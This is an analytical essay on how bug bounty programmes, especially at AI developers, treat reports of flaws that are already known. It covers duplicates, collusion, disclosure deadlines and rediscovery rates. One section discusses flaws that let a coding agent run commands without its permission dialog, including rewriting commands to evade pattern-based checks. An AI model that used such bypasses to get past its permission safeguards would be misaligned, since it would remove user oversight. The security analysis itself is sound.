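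These checks should stop most people from collecting ten payments under ten invented names. People used the fake accounts that Bugcrowd describes mainly to submit bad reports, and duplicate reports currently earn little. Paying for known flaws would give people a new reason to cheat, so the current amount of cheating is a poor predictor of how much there would be.

Identity checks don't stop a researcher from recruiting real friends. If a friend wants $500 for sending in a copy of the report, the finder still makes $2,000. The developer could interview reporters, ask for their notes, or look for reports that share wording or unusual mistakes. But two honest researchers who use the same AI model may produce very similar reports, so similarity is weak evidence of copying. Rejecting every report that resembles an earlier one would often punish honest people.

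Paying for known flaws would also let employees profit from the bounty programme by leaking open tickets to a friend, which they can't do if known flaws earn nothing. At $2,500 per flaw, a list of 200 open tickets would be worth up to $500,000 to the friend, who wouldn't have to find anything. Engineers, contractors and staff who sort reports would be best placed to leak the list, since they all need access to tickets to do their jobs.

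Employees can already sell flaws elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy attacks and resell them, tend to offer far more than bounty programmes, but only for a narrow range of flaws. Paying for known flaws would therefore increase the temptation to sell most for ordinary flaws that no broker wants. Selling those through a bounty programme would also feel less serious than selling them to a criminal, since the worst outcome for the developer is a duplicate report.

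A company could reduce the risk by recording who opens each ticket and checking whether that person has links to any outsider who reports the same flaw soon afterwards. It could also pay only the first outsider to report each flaw. That would limit the friend to one payment per flaw, but it wouldn't help much if the friend had the whole list of known flaws.

### When the money runs out

Paying for known flaws would also come at a bad time for bounty budgets. The Internet Bug Bounty is a shared fund that pays for flaws in open-source software. HackerOne (2026), which runs it, stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026 because AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes a report that the fund had awarded more than $1.5 million. Node.js'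 *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project, whose software is widely used to run JavaScript on servers, had to pause its own bounties because it relied on the fund.

The fund paid only after developers had fixed a flaw and published an advisory, and gave 80% of the reward to the finder and 20% to the project. By September 2023, HackerOne had also added a rule that only the first reporter could collect. The fund still had to stop despite these strict rules. HackerOne did not say that the fund had run out of money, and gave more weight to the shortage of people to make repairs, which more payments to finders would not have eased.

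GitHub has cut the rewards in its public bug bounty programme. For flaws reported on or after 27 July 2026, it pays $10,000 for a critical flaw and $5,000 for a serious one (GitHub, 2026). The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) gives the old range for critical flaws as $20,000 to more than $30,000. Researchers with a good record can join an invitation-only programme that still pays $30,000 or more. Newcomers can submit up to four reports while they build a record.

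For someone in Dana's position, who faces a 70% chance that the flaw is already known, the cut reduces expected pay for a critical flaw from at least $6,000 to $3,000. Looking for one costs her $4,000, so she stops. GitHub presumably accepts losing some people like her in return for fewer bad reports. It would be hard to persuade such a company to start paying for flaws it already has on record.

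If researchers don't change their behaviour and q is 0.7, a budget of $100,000 covers about 33 reports when known flaws earn nothing, and ten of those reports describe new flaws. If known flaws earn a quarter of the bounty, the same budget covers 21 reports, with about six new flaws. The developer also has to read and check every report, including those it doesn't pay for.

### Caps, exploits, patches and deadlines

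The simplest protection against cheating is to cap the number of payments per flaw, but a cap low enough to discourage cheating will usually be too low to discourage the developer from delaying a fix. If the developer pays for at most three reports of a known flaw, it can't lose more than $7,500 on that flaw, however many names or friends a cheat uses. But at ten reports every 42 days, it would reach the cap in about 13 days and owe nothing more for further delay. For payments to continue for 90 days, the cap would have to allow about 21 of them, or $52,500.

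Requiring a working exploit keeps out people who have only read a short description of the flaw. It does less to prevent collusion, because a finder can share the exploit with her friends as easily as the report. The requirement is also becoming easier to meet. The Internet Governance Project reports that Mythos turned a known Linux kernel flaw into an exploit that gave full control of the machine in under a day and for less than $2,000. If a programme paid $2,500 for each known flaw, somebody could profit by working through public lists of unpatched flaws. This might suit a contest set up to collect exploits, but an ordinary programme would be paying for work it didn't need.

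A developer could instead pay for a patch. If it accepts only one patch for each flaw, nobody gains by submitting the same one under several names, and the money goes towards the missing fix. The Internet Governance Project expects bounty programmes to move in this direction, but warns that somebody still has to check the patches. In the tests it describes, about 20% of the patches from even the best AI system were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Paying outsiders for patches is also practical mainly for open-source software.

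The last option is to pay for known flaws only if the developer misses a repair deadline. Suppose the developer has 90 days from the date it first recorded the flaw, and then owes $2,500 for each further report until users have a fix. A developer that meets the deadline pays nothing extra, which removes most of the opportunity for cheating. A late developer faces the full $595 a day. Developers also have less to gain from exaggerating how long they have known about a flaw, because an earlier date would bring the deadline forward. They would still be tempted to choose a date just before the report arrived, so outsiders would need some way to check their records.

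A deadline does little to attract researchers. If one known flaw in five is still open after 90 days, Dana's expected pay is $3,000 + 0.7 × 0.2 × $2,500 = $3,350, and she still stays away. People who have found an overdue flaw would also have a reason to report it under several names. The developer could avoid this by paying a fixed $595 for each day it is late, regardless of how many reports it receives, to a fund for open-source maintainers. Reporters would then gain nothing from fake names or a slow repair.

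## Does payment make known flaws public sooner or later?

Payment can speed up or delay publication, depending mainly on what a researcher has to promise in return. A company that pays her to keep quiet until it gives permission can delay publication for as long as it likes, but a programme that pays her only after she publishes gives her a reason to publish promptly.

Suppose a company makes an inference server that customers install on their own machines. Omar reports a flaw in the server on 1 March, and Lena reports the same flaw on 10 April. The company releases a fix on 10 May, and most customers install it by 9 June.

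### What a second reporter can do

On 10 April, the company tells Lena that it already knows about the flaw and won't pay her. She can wait for the fix, publish the flaw, sell it, or report it to someone else, such as the company's customers or CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

Suppose a blog post about the flaw would bring Lena $2,000 of consulting work, but only if nobody else publishes first. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else will publish before 9 June, waiting until then costs her $1,000 on average. A payment of $1,500 would persuade her to wait until most customers are safe, but not to keep quiet forever.

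The company's reply also makes the flaw harder to sell, because a buyer has to expect a fix. But the longer the company leaves the flaw open, the less a buyer will worry about one.

Lena may not get that reply quickly. Bug Bounty World's *The world of bug bounty june 3th* reported that HackerOne planned to send severe reports from established researchers to human reviewers within hours. A newcomer would presumably wait longer and might publish before learning that a fix was coming.

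Once the company releases the fix on 10 May, Lena's silence protects customers less, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the server to find the flaw. Customers also need to know that the update fixes a serious flaw. Lena would do best to announce the flaw that day but hold back her working exploit until most customers have installed the fix.

Prize money can also delay the first report. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, Jia Jie describes a Linux exploit he prepared for the TyphoonPwn contest but never got to demonstrate. A few days later, he learned that another finder, KyleBot, had reported the same flaw two days before the contest. Without that report, the kernel's developers might not have heard about the flaw until after the contest.

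### Which terms delay publication?

Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) describes coordinated disclosure as a compromise between researchers who believed companies would fix flaws only under public pressure and companies that worried publication would help attackers. It argues that paid bounties and bounty platforms have since changed disclosure significantly. A bounty contract can require secrecy without setting a date for publication, which removes the deadline that put pressure on the company.

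The table shows when Lena could publish under different terms. The date of 30 May is 90 days after Omar's report.

| Terms for Lena | If the company releases the fix on 10 May | If it never releases a fix |
|---|---|---|
| No money and no promise | From 10 April | From 10 April |
| No money, and no publishing without permission | When the company agrees | Possibly never |
| Money for silence until the company agrees | When the company agrees | Possibly never |
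| Money for silence until 30 days after the fix, or until 30 May if there is none | 9 June | 30 May |
| Money only after a fix and publication | Any time, but she has a reason to publish soon after 10 May | Any time, but she earns nothing |

Immunefi bans researchers from publishing a report if the project closed it as duplicate or known, which puts unpaid researchers in the second row. They get no bounty and can't complain publicly about the details. Google's kernelCTF belongs in the last row, as did the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid only after a project had published an advisory.

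Paying for silence until a fixed date seems the most sensible choice for an ordinary programme, as long as the date is counted from the first report. If Lena's own 90 days started on 10 April, she would have to stay quiet until 9 July. The company shouldn't get 40 extra days just because a second person found the flaw.

If a company pays for silence with no end date, it avoids a deadline that could push it to patch sooner. In the Pixel case, Google brought its fix forward after the second reporter announced when he would publish. He could not have set that deadline if he had already accepted money to stay silent indefinitely.

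It also helps if the money comes from somebody who doesn't mind publication, such as the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which organises Pwn2Own and sets its own deadlines for developers. ZDI wrote in *New disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* that cutting its deadline from 180 days to 120 had helped developers fix flaws faster. That is ZDI's judgement of its own policy, and developers may have been getting faster anyway. But a developer can't extend ZDI's deadline by paying the researcher more.

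### How often do two people find the same flaw?

If nobody else was going to find the flaw, Lena's silence would be fairly harmless. Researchers have disagreed about the likelihood of a second discovery since long before AI tools could find flaws. Some argued that if second discoveries are rare, developers shouldn't look for flaws to patch, because each patch shows attackers where a flaw was. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued that when one person finds a flaw, somebody else probably found it recently or will soon.

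Early evidence of how often different people find the same flaw was thin. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) describes Andy Ozment's study of Microsoft's security bulletins, in which 14 flaws, or 7.69% of those listed, had more than one discoverer. Finifter and colleagues found an average rate of 4.6% for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and a similar rate for Firefox. Herr and colleagues later argued that the true rate was higher than the 1% to 9% reported until then.

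Atefi and colleagues used much more data, collecting 25,358 valid security reports from Chromium's public tracker (2008 to 2022) and 6,066 from Firefox's (2012 to 2022). They removed repeat reports by the same person and counted duplicates from different people as rediscoveries. The table separates stable releases, which most people use, from development releases, which mainly testers use.

| Browser and release | Flaws with a later finder | Average days to patch | Outside reporters |
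|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.6% | 81 | 1,297 |
| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 12 | 198 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.3% | 74 | 413 |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 103 | 285 |

These percentages depend on how long the flaws stayed open. Chromium's developers patched flaws in development releases within 12 days on average, which left others little time to find them. Google also tells researchers that faster fixes reduce the chance of a duplicate report.

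To allow for this, Atefi and colleagues estimated the chance that somebody rediscovers a flaw on day t after the first report, given that it is still unpatched. For Chromium, the chance is roughly

0.01 × t^(−0.70)

This adds up to about 10 rediscoveries for every 100 flaws left open for 90 days. The Firefox curve gives about 13. Because the 0.01 is rounded, the true totals could be up to 50% lower or higher.

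About a third of rediscoveries of Chromium flaws come in the first week. By day 40, when Lena reports the server flaw, the daily chance of rediscovery has fallen to about a thirteenth of its first-day level. Atefi and colleagues suggest that there is a limited pool of easy flaws, which several people find quickly, while other flaws can stay hidden for a long time. If so, the first few weeks of secrecy are the most dangerous for an easy flaw, and a 90-day deadline comes too late to help much.

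The tracker data include only people who reported what they found. An attacker who finds a flaw and uses it quietly doesn't appear as a second finder, so the rates could understate the danger. But some duplicates may come from friends who shared a discovery. The data end in September 2022, before AI tools changed how people look for flaws.

### What maintainers saw in 2026

Reports from 2026 suggest that rediscovery has become much more common, at least in some projects. In the mailing-list discussion that Stanley started, Douglas Bagnall wrote that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. That is over three times the rate for stable browser releases, though Bagnall's figure is one maintainer's impression rather than a count.

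Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, told Stanley and the others that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. According to *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched*, his colleague Willy Tarreau wrote in March that the kernel's security team was now seeing duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before.

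Duplicate reports were new to the kernel team, but Chromium's tracker already had about 18 for every 100 original reports before the current AI tools existed, probably because so many people were searching Chromium for bugs to earn bounties. AI may be giving less popular targets the kind of attention that only browsers used to get.

Duplicates may not be common everywhere. A company called ROI AI said it had sent about a dozen reports to OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, and told Stanley that nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. If Samba's figure applied and each repeated flaw had two reporters, one report in four would be a duplicate, and a set of 12 reports would contain none only about 3% of the time. So OpenStack may get fewer duplicates than Samba, or its volunteers may not have finished checking.

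AI tools also don't all find the same flaws. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test by Eddie Zhang, who tried several tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. One AI agent ran for almost 12 hours and missed it. The leading commercial models found it only some of the time, but a model running on Zhang's own computer found it every time because his software made it read the code file by file. Two people who use similar methods may therefore find the same flaw in an afternoon, while someone with a more expensive tool misses it.

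In late April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people buy things from a company's website without paying. The company replied that it had first heard about the flaw in March and that he was the eleventh person to report it. By his count, all eleven reports arrived within about six weeks.

At the Chromium rate, a flaw left open for six weeks would attract about 0.07 further reports, not ten. But the figure of ten comes from one anecdote, which nobody can check because Anand didn't name the company. People are also more likely to write about being the eleventh to report a flaw than about finding one that nobody else found, and many people would look for a way to get free goods.

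Anand's response is also evidence of how a second reporter behaves. Because the flaw was still open when he wrote about it, he described the delay publicly but withheld the company's name and the technical details. An unpaid researcher can put some pressure on a company this way without helping attackers, but the pressure is weak if nobody knows which company it is.

Sometimes the other person who finds the flaw is an attacker. *New Age of Collisions* (2026), by the security firm Searchlight Cyber, describes how the firm used AI to find a way past the login of cPanel, software that runs many websites. The firm had a working attack by 4 April. Later that month, it learned from the news that attackers had been using the flaw since at least February.

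Searchlight Cyber doesn't say when it told cPanel about the login flaw, but it says its customers often get checks for new flaws weeks or months before public disclosure, so secrecy has some commercial value to the firm. A bounty for known flaws would have to compete with that value and with offers from exploit buyers.

### The embargo that broke in a day

People often cite Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux kernel flaws, as proof that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Together, the two let an ordinary user take full control of a machine running any major version of Linux. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reports that Hyunwoo Kim told the kernel's maintainers about them privately on 29 and 30 April 2026, and sent patches to the network developers' mailing list.

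On 7 May, Kim sent the details and his exploit to a private list for the companies and volunteers who distribute Linux. The recipients were supposed to keep these secret until 12 May. But somebody else published an exploit for one of the flaws on 7 May, and Kim then published everything with the distributors' agreement. Users had no patches to install. LWN, a news site about Linux, wrote that nobody yet knew whether the other person had found the flaw independently.

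That evening, SiCk (2026) wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that he had built his public exploit from the fix, which was already in the networking developers' public source code. He denied that anyone had leaked it to him from the private list. If he is right, his exploit was an n-day, and it shows that an embargo can't protect users for long once anyone can read the fix. It is only weak evidence of how often people rediscover secret flaws.

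Paying a second reporter wouldn't have helped, because confidentiality binds only people who submit a report and accept the programme's terms. Anyone can read a public fix and write an exploit without contacting a bounty programme.

### Is 90 days too long?

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* presents Anand's argument that the usual 90-day disclosure limit is out of date. The limit is based on the assumptions that the first person to find a flaw is probably the only one who has found it, and that attackers need time to turn a patch into an attack. Anand says he used AI to turn a patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. His exploit could only crash a test program on his own machine, so it doesn't show that more serious attacks can be built as quickly. He wants companies to fix every critical flaw immediately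 and researchers to give them as little time as possible.

Some maintainers have begun to doubt embargoes. Tarreau told Stanley that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same problem. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed Stanley to kernel developers and the makers of several internet address servers who seemed to agree. On this view, a flaw that an AI tool found is effectively public already, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders from acting.

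Stanley was less sure. He pointed out that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that others could easily use them to find the same flaw amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. He still planned to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, partly because of workload. He had described his projects' private processes as "bursting at the seams".

Early publication can also discourage researchers. ROI AI told Stanley it was disappointed when OpenStack published one of ROI AI's serious reports, and suggested it would have acted differently if it had known OpenStack would do so.

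The strongest reason to keep some secrecy is that users need time to install a fix. Bagnall pointed out to Stanley that if AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch, it matters more that everyone releases the patch at once. Tarreau instead proposes releasing the fix without an embargo and leaving unneeded details out of its description. Yves-Alexis Perez objected, in a reply preserved in Stanley's thread, that people who package the software for others then miss security fixes because nothing marks them as important. AI tools can check every change for hidden fixes, so vague descriptions may mislead defenders more than attackers.

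Others defend coordination more broadly. In an essay published by Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees argue from history, without measurements, that shared disclosure rules sped up fixes by reducing panic and giving both sides reasons to cooperate. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments and companies to coordinate patches on a large scale, but also to repair flaws much faster.

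Much of this disagreement goes away if writing a fix and installing it have separate time limits. Frequent rediscovery is a reason to give developers less time to write the fix, since users are unprotected while they wait. Quick exploits are a reason to help people install the patch before anyone publishes a ready-made attack. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has set separate limits since 2021. It gives developers 90 days to release a fix and, if they meet the deadline, waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details.

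In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Lena would have learned from such an announcement that somebody had already reported a flaw in the server, and the company would have faced a public deadline without attackers learning where to look.

### Does frequent rediscovery make a duplicate worth more?

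ROI AI argued to Stanley and the other maintainers that duplicate reports are a good signal of what to fix first. A simple calculation supports this. If one finder in ten keeps a flaw secret, perhaps to use it, there is a 10% chance that somebody has already found the flaw and kept quiet when the first report arrives. The chance rises to 19% by the second report and 69% by the eleventh.

The second report raises the chance by nine percentage points, but the eleventh raises it by only about three and a half. By then, the company should have started an urgent repair anyway. The company therefore has a reason to pay for an early duplicate, especially if it had been treating the flaw as unimportant, but a much weaker reason to pay all eleven people.

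Buying silence also gets harder as more people find the flaw. If each reporter has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that eleven reporters all keep it is 57%. Payments might raise each person's chance to 99%, which would raise the chance that all eleven keep it to about 90%. But the company can't pay finders who never contact it, and they are the most likely to attack its customers.

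Payment would also make duplicates less informative. If an AI tool can find the server flaw for $50 and the company pays $2,500 for each report, people will run the tool just to collect the money. The company would receive many reports even if no attacker was interested in the server. Unpaid duplicates are better evidence of how many people would have found the flaw anyway.

Those extra reports would take time to read, even if they were correct. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, wrote on daniel.haxx.se that worthless AI reports had practically disappeared since spring 2026. His problem is now a large number of good reports, each hundreds of lines long. A company that has to sort through duplicates has less time to write the fix that would stop them.

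A company could get some of the same information by running popular AI tools on its own code. If a tool finds a flaw the company already has on record, the company should assume that outsiders can find it too. Outsiders might also find a flaw that the company's tools miss, since several tools in Zhang's test missed a flaw that another found every time.

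## How do AI developers treat known flaws in their products and serving software?

AI developers are better placed than most companies to find flaws in their own code before outsiders do, because they make the AI tools used in the search. The Hacker News described in July 2026 how a security team can run such a tool on every change to its company's code and give it details of the running system that outsiders lack. In Google's own tests, which nobody has independently verified, a version of its Gemini model trained for security work found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, while the ordinary version found 47. It therefore matters more at AI developers than at most companies how they treat flaws that their own staff recorded first.

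### What the written rules promise

Anthropic published its bounty policy on 7 May 2026. On the same day, according to a notice on HackerOne, it closed an older reporting programme and directed researchers to the bounty programme instead. When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report it received, as long as its staff can reproduce the problem. It pays a single bounty for multiple flaws with the same underlying cause.

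The policy has no general rule about flaws that only Anthropic's staff had recorded. The best clue to how Anthropic handles them is its response to Aonan Guan's Claude Code report, which it marked as a duplicate, saying its own team had already fixed the flaw. Anthropic might be more generous about a flaw that was still open, but the policy doesn't require this.

A version of OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules from before March 2025 is closer to Bugcrowd's idea of paying for whatever causes a change. OpenAI promised to credit the first person to report a unique flaw if the report "leads to a code or configuration change". The promise covers credit, not money, but it suggests how OpenAI might think about known flaws. A researcher would have a better claim if the ticket had sat untouched until the report arrived than if an engineer had already scheduled the fix, in which case OpenAI could argue that the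 report led to nothing.

Those rules offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and at most $20,000. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. Most researchers receive far less. Quinn, a writer for the news site DIGIT, reported that OpenAI's security programme had rewarded 417 flaws and that its average payment over the previous three months was $590.95. Paying half for known flaws would therefore cost OpenAI about $295 per flaw on average, and up to $50,000 for the worst.

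Microsoft can still pay the first outsider who reports a flaw it already knows about internally. This rule covers its bounty programmes in general, so it should apply to AI products too. Microsoft may pay before it releases a fix, but the researcher has to keep the report confidential until the fix is out. Google's general rules don't promise an award for flaws it already knows about.

Meta reduces some payouts, apparently because of how little harm a flaw could do rather than because Meta already knew about it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes two of Meta's grounds for a deduction, both of which concern potential harm. One is that a flaw gives only "limited internal access".

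NVIDIA is relevant here mostly because other companies use its software to serve their models. The organisers of Pwn2Own, not the company itself, paid for known flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server.

Many smaller AI companies have no bounty rules. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 40% paid bounties, about 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% offered only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 36% had no public way to report a flaw. That share was only 8% among companies that build AI models, but 68% among those that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms.

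Companies that mention AI flaws in their rules mostly treat ordinary security problems in AI systems like those in any other product. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it. Of 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used their usual rates, nine paid more than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Piao and colleagues sorted the policies' contents into 15 elements, such as scope and rewards, but none was specifically about duplicate reports, so their figures don't show how many companies pay for known flaws.

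### Anthropic's repair in progress

Anthropic's policy contains an unusual notice about Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on a user's computer and is supposed to show a dialog box asking for permission first. Anthropic says it is working on "a more holistic fix" for flaws that let commands run without that permission. In the meantime, it welcomes reports of such flaws but warns that it will probably close a report as a duplicate if the broader fix will resolve the flaw.

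Suppose that while Anthropic is working on the repair, a researcher finds a way past the dialog box that nobody has reported and Anthropic's engineers have never thought of. Most programmes would call her the first reporter, but under this notice she would probably get nothing, because Anthropic has already recorded the general weakness her method exploits.

There is a good argument for this. Suppose Claude Code decided whether a command needed permission by comparing it with a list of suspicious patterns. There might be hundreds of ways to rewrite a command so that it matched none of them. Anthropic could add a pattern each time somebody reported a new method, or replace the list with a better check that stopped them all. If it chose the better check but still paid $2,000 for each of 40 reports, it would spend $80,000, mostly to learn about code it was about to replace. Bugcrowd would also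 count all 40 as one flaw, since one repair fixes them all.

The notice also warns researchers, so Priya could have read it and chosen another target before she started work. Mysk, by comparison, waited almost six months to learn that Apple considered its macOS report a duplicate.

But a single root cause is a reason to pay only one bounty, not to pay none. If Anthropic has already paid an outsider for finding the underlying weakness, Priya is in much the same position as any second reporter. If its own staff found it, no outsider has earned anything for it. Anthropic's other rules make this look worse, because a report that leads only to a documentation change can earn $100.

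Users also remain exposed until the repair is finished, and the policy gives no date for that. Criminals will keep looking for ways past the dialog box, but researchers who expect no payment will look elsewhere. Anthropic will then hear about fewer of these bypasses, even though it could use them to test the new check.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic now thinks that if one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If so, Priya's method probably won't stay secret for long, which strengthens this objection.

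Anthropic also has to predict what the repair will fix, because the new check may not exist yet when it closes Priya's report. It could save every report it closes under the notice and try each method again once the repair is finished. If a method still worked, it would clearly exploit a separate flaw, and Anthropic could pay the full bounty to whoever reported it first.

If 5% of the 40 methods survived, Anthropic would pay $4,000 instead of $80,000 and learn about two flaws in its new design. Priya's expected reward would be only $100, so this wouldn't attract many researchers, but it would be fairer to those who reported anyway.

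Anthropic can sometimes fix a flaw without waiting for a broad repair. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes a flaw that let Claude Code read a forbidden file by following a link to it. Anthropic fixed that flaw separately, and users with automatic updates received the fix. The flaw involved reading files, not running commands, so it may not belong to the group that the notice covers. But if Anthropic rushed out a separate fix for Priya's method, it would have no good reason to call her report a duplicate.

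The notice was still in force on 13 June 2026, when the history of Anthropic's policy listed only the May version. Anthropic may have since finished the repair and removed the notice, but that wouldn't help Priya, because the old version still applies to flaws reported before a change to the policy.

She would also have to stay silent. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. Under its older rules, OpenAI at least aimed to allow publication within 90 days of a report.

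Anthropic is stricter with other companies. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time Anthropic gives them before it discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The new limits apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. They don't generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. It would be fairer if they did, because a researcher whose report Anthropic had closed without payment could then at least publish it after 30 or 45 days.

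### A flaw in somebody else's code

Much of the software that serves a model comes from outside the company that trained it. Suppose an AI developer runs an open-source inference server, and somebody publishes a flaw in it on day 0. The project releases a patch on day 20, but the AI developer doesn't install it until day 60.

Two clauses in Anthropic's policy would apply to reports of such a flaw. Under one, Anthropic decides case by case on "public zero-day vulnerabilities" that have had an official patch for less than seven days. The other excludes "widely publicized" zero-days that have no patch, or have had one for less than 30 days, although Anthropic may still choose to pay. The policy uses "zero-day" loosely, since most people would call a flaw with a patch an n-day.

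The table shows what happens to the first outside report if it arrives on different days and the flaw has received wide publicity.

| Day of report | Age of patch | Seven-day clause | 30-day exclusion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No patch yet | Does not apply | Applies | No payment |
| 25 | 5 days | Applies | Applies | Unclear |
| 40 | 20 days | Does not apply | Applies | No payment |
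| 55 | 35 days | Does not apply | Does not apply | Ordinary bounty possible |

The clauses overlap from day 20 to day 26, when Anthropic both promises to consider each report and excludes it. If the seven-day clause is meant for flaws that are public but have attracted little attention, the first report of such a flaw could earn an ordinary bounty on day 10, would need a special decision on day 25, and could earn an ordinary bounty again on day 40. It is hard to see why anyone would want eligibility to change this way. Anthropic could remove the confusion by deleting the seven-day clause and applying the 30-day exclusion to every public flaw.

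Anthropic's rules allow it to pay for a report of a flaw that has been public for 55 days. This is sensible because a developer that knows about the flaw may not know that one of its own machines still has it. A company can easily patch 500 servers and miss one.

The researcher still can't be sure of getting the bounty. If the developer's own scanner had already noticed the forgotten server, Anthropic could treat the report as a duplicate, as it did with Guan's. Anthropic also offers a discretionary $100 for flaws "fixed by third parties coordinated by Anthropic". That clause seems meant for cases where Anthropic passes a report to the software's maintainers. But the open-source project wrote the patch in this example, so Anthropic might offer $100 here too.

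A fixed waiting period also gives researchers a reason to delay reporting flaws. Somebody who notices the unpatched server on day 40 would earn nothing by reporting it that day, but could earn a full bounty by waiting until day 50. Microsoft's 30-day rule for published flaws in other companies' software has the same problem.

To get early reports, the developer would have to pay something for them even if it then patched the server immediately. Suppose it accepted a report on day 40 but paid on day 50 only if the flaw was still open. The report would probably lead the developer to install the patch before then, and the researcher would lose the bounty.

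### Should the project or the company pay?

The open-source project made the mistake, and its patch protects everyone who uses the server, but the project may consist of a few volunteers with no money for bounties. The company running the server earns money from it and decides when to install patches. Google and Microsoft have accepted some responsibility for outside code. Quinn reports that both extended their bounty programmes to outside open-source code that affects their cloud services. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* carries a notice that Microsoft was extending its programme to all its products and to third-party code.

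If several companies run the same serving software, a researcher who finds a flaw in it may have to contact each one separately. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about each company's own systems. Companies that receive a report don't normally pass it on to others. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations at once.

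A shared report would make it easier to warn everyone, but it wouldn't settle who pays. If five companies each paid $10,000 for the same flaw in the open-source server, the researcher would receive $50,000, and the volunteers who wrote the patch would receive nothing. If all five said the project was responsible, the researcher might receive nothing either. It would make more sense for each company to put $4,000 into a shared fund, which could pay $10,000 to the researcher and $10,000 to the volunteers. The Internet Bug Bounty worked somewhat like this before it stopped taking submissions, although it gave projects a smaller share.

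Once a patch exists, the open-source project has met its responsibility. From day 20 to day 60, only the company running the server can protect its customers, so the company alone should pay any bounty for a report made during that period.

NVIDIA's Triton is a different case because a rich company maintains it. FuzzingLabs demonstrated a known flaw in Triton in May 2025, but NVIDIA did not release a fix until September. Until then, companies that ran Triton had no fix to install, and most had no way of knowing that they needed one. NVIDIA had the information and the engineers, so it would have been the right company to pay for reports during those months. Companies that still hadn't installed the fix long after September would have been solely at fault.

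Responsibility also depends on who chose the software. Users can give Claude Code access to outside tools and data by connecting it to MCP servers. In its documentation, as of September 2025, Anthropic advises users to write these servers themselves or get them from providers they trust, and states that it does not manage or audit them. It seems reasonable for Anthropic not to pay for flaws in a program that a user chose to install. Customers who send requests to Claude over the internet don't choose the inference server, so the same reasoning wouldn't apply to flaws in that server.

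Users can miss a warning even when one company makes both the component and the product. SecurityWeek describes an earlier Claude Code flaw, found by another researcher, in which a setting meant to block all outgoing network traffic allowed all of it. The flaw lasted from 20 October to 26 November 2025. Anthropic issued a CVE number for the software library that contained the mistake, but not for Claude Code. Guan complained that most Claude Code users had never heard of the library and had no way to learn that their protection had been off.

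### When the company knows before the project does

AI tools are quickly adding to the number of known flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October 2026 that these organisations had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported just over 9,300 patches released so far. If each patch repaired one flaw, about 93% of the flaws had no patch. The true share may be lower, since one patch can repair several flaws. Most of this software probably has nothing to do with serving AI models.

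Some of these flaws are known to the company that found them but not to the people who could fix them. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic says that it and its security partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report to maintainers. If one of these were in an inference server that Anthropic runs, Anthropic could protect its own machine by restricting who can send it requests, while every other company using the server stayed exposed. If Priya then reported the flaw to Anthropic, the company could truthfully say that it already knew.

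A company should be able to call a flaw in somebody else's software "known", and refuse to pay a researcher for reporting it, only if it has already told the software's maintainers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI discovers while using other people's software. A report sent under such a policy would give the company a dated record that a third party could confirm.

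### Stolen weights and private conversations

An inference server holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards. The server also usually handles customers' questions and the model's answers in readable form. A flaw that gives an attacker control of the server can therefore expose both the weights and these conversations.

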